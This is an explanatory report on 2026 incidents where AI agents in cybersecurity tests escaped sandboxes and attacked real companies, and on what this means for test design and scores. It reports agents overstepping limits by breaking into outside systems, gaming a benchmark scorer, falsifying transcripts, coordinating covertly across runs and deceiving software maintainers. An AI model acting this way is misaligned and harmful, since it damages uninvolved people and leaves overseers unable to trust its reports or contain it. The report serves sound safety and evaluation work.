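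An isolated test should not affect outsiders or give the agent outside help, and the tester should be able to reset everything the agent touched. A single leak can break all three guarantees, as one of Anthropic's tests shows. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent had to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it got in.

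In one test described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the made-up target company happened to share its name with a real website, and the sandbox had an open internet connection. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

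These runs exposed a company that had nothing to do with the test to attack. They also stopped measuring what the tester wanted to know, because success depended on how well the company had protected its website rather than on the difficulty of the exercise. Testers can't reset a real company's systems, and once the company has repaired them, a second laboratory would face a different target, even with permission to attack.

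A test can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. Irregular, the contractor that supplied the environment, points out in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that people register new websites all the time. A company name that nobody used when the tester chose it may belong to a real business by the next run.

### The disclosed cases

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a separate case in a test by Irregular. Meta acknowledged a similar case the next day (Reuters, 2026). Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper revealed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

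| Developer and date | Who ran the test | Missing safeguard, as disclosed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic, with Irregular's environment | Internet connection open by mistake; no live monitoring | Agents entered the systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI, July; disclosed 21 July | OpenAI | Isolation too weak; no monitoring of the models' reasoning | Agents entered Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data |
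| OpenAI; disclosed 4 August | Irregular | Internet connection open by mistake | An agent entered one real website |
| Meta; disclosed 5 August | Irregular | Internet connection open by mistake | An agent entered another company's systems |
| Google, May; confirmed 18 September | Irregular | Internet connection open by mistake | An agent entered the systems of three companies; Google reports no harm |

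Irregular says the four cases that involve it all come from the same underlying issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios. It is also unclear whether the open internet connection was simply a mistake. A source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the test realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Outsiders can't settle either question from what Irregular has published. A critic quoted by The Record complained that Irregular's post contains nothing an outside reader could prove false.

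In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got around the isolation rather than using a connection that had been left open. In early July, OpenAI repaired a service that agents had misused, then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had found another way to communicate with each other, and they soon reached the internet again. One team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people in charge of the repair did not understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company already had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

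Such events can be rare and still do serious damage. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a rate of less than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At one in 10,000, a laboratory that made 1,000 trial runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Testers therefore have to check every connection directly, because agents behaving well in a sandbox doesn't prove that it is sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

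Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, and the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Their responses to signs that the systems were real varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A program it had released ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.
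- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the comparison was not controlled. Each model faced a different scenario, and two of the three results come from a single run. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says that Claude, by contrast, did not stop, but that is true of only two of the three Claude models.

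### Internet access on purpose

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, to compare a new network with an existing one. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which let them download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

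Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are not a clean comparison of the two models because the runs affected each other. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages and accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also used access details that another developer's agent had left in public. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained line of activity. AISI and GitHub, the code platform where much of this happened, have since removed what the agents left behind. A second laboratory that repeated the 122 runs would therefore start from a different state and might get quite different rates.

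A test with live access can still show how an agent treats outsiders it is able to reach. In a sealed test, an agent may leave outsiders alone only because it can't reach them. AISI's agents had live access, and some tried to deceive real people although nobody had told them to. Irregular also argues that because real attackers use the internet, a sealed test may underestimate how much a model could help them.

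AISI's evidence has limits too. Some of its instructions contained errors that led agents to believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its scope, though agents also did so in some runs with correct instructions. The instructions named the networks that agents could attack but didn't explain what agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI also can't tell when an agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, so an agent on the real internet may not act as if the consequences were real.

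A tester can get some of the benefit of access to real systems with less risk by copying the download sites that agents need and simulating the people they might contact. Each run would need its own copy, or agents could leave things there for agents in other runs. This setup keeps the test repeatable, but an agent may behave differently if it notices that the people are simulated.

### What the Hugging Face attack means for scores

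OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw to retrieve a flag. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

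OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR's conclusion rests on better evidence, including about 1,300 full transcripts, but the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. On either account, the tested agents had stopped trying to solve the tasks as intended and were looking for another way to pass.

Many of the agents could not have solved their tasks honestly. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. METR found that the agents had usually received tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the benchmark. Most agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so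 the flag alone would have been enough to pass.

A score from such a test could therefore be far too high. If agents had passed all 198 tasks by cheating, the score would have risen by 22 percentage points without the agents getting any better at the work. According to OpenAI, the attack itself did not raise the score. Someone who saw only the score could not have known that the agents had spent days attacking another company.

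The messages also make the usual margin of error wrong, because a single discovery could change hundreds of results. If the results of 1,200 agents had a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as ten independent results. The same problem can arise whenever agents find a place to leave notes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also used an outside wiki to share tips on how to cheat in evaluations.

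Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR's team examined, which makes reading transcripts a less reliable way to detect cheating. The changes were small, and the team could still reconstruct much of what had happened. Even so, a laboratory that wants others to rely on its transcripts needs to record them where the agent can't alter them.

Impossible tasks can help check a score, because a pass on one means the scorer or the isolation has failed. They also seem to encourage risky behaviour if the agent has no acceptable way to give up. WebArena avoids this by accepting "N/A" as the correct answer to its impossible tasks. OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

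### Changes in testing practice

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert, and OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By late August, OpenAI was slowly resuming some research under new controls, while other work still needed upgrades. Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor.

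AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every tool-using evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also developing automated attacks on its own sandboxes to test their isolation continuously.

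Most of the rules for contractors were still plans when the companies announced them. Irregular intends to write down the set-up and assumptions of each test with its customers, and to check before each run whether a fictional name now belongs to someone. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring, incident reporting and conditions for stopping a test. A written agreement would also help with repeating a test, since Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether the sandbox was online.

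Companies have no common rule for which incidents they must disclose. Google said it did not need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked, while Anthropic published a case in which its model had also stopped. OpenAI, responding to the report about the wiki, argued that the industry lacks a standard for such disclosures. Until one exists, the number of incidents a company has announced is a poor measure of how often its agents leave their test environments.

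The new safeguards also make later scores harder to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. Those instructions may also make a model less likely to attempt the legitimate parts of a hacking task. If monitoring software stops a run, the tester has to decide whether to count it as a failure or leave it out. To compare scores from before and after July 2026, a laboratory therefore needs to know which safeguards each test used and how the tester scored any interrupted runs.
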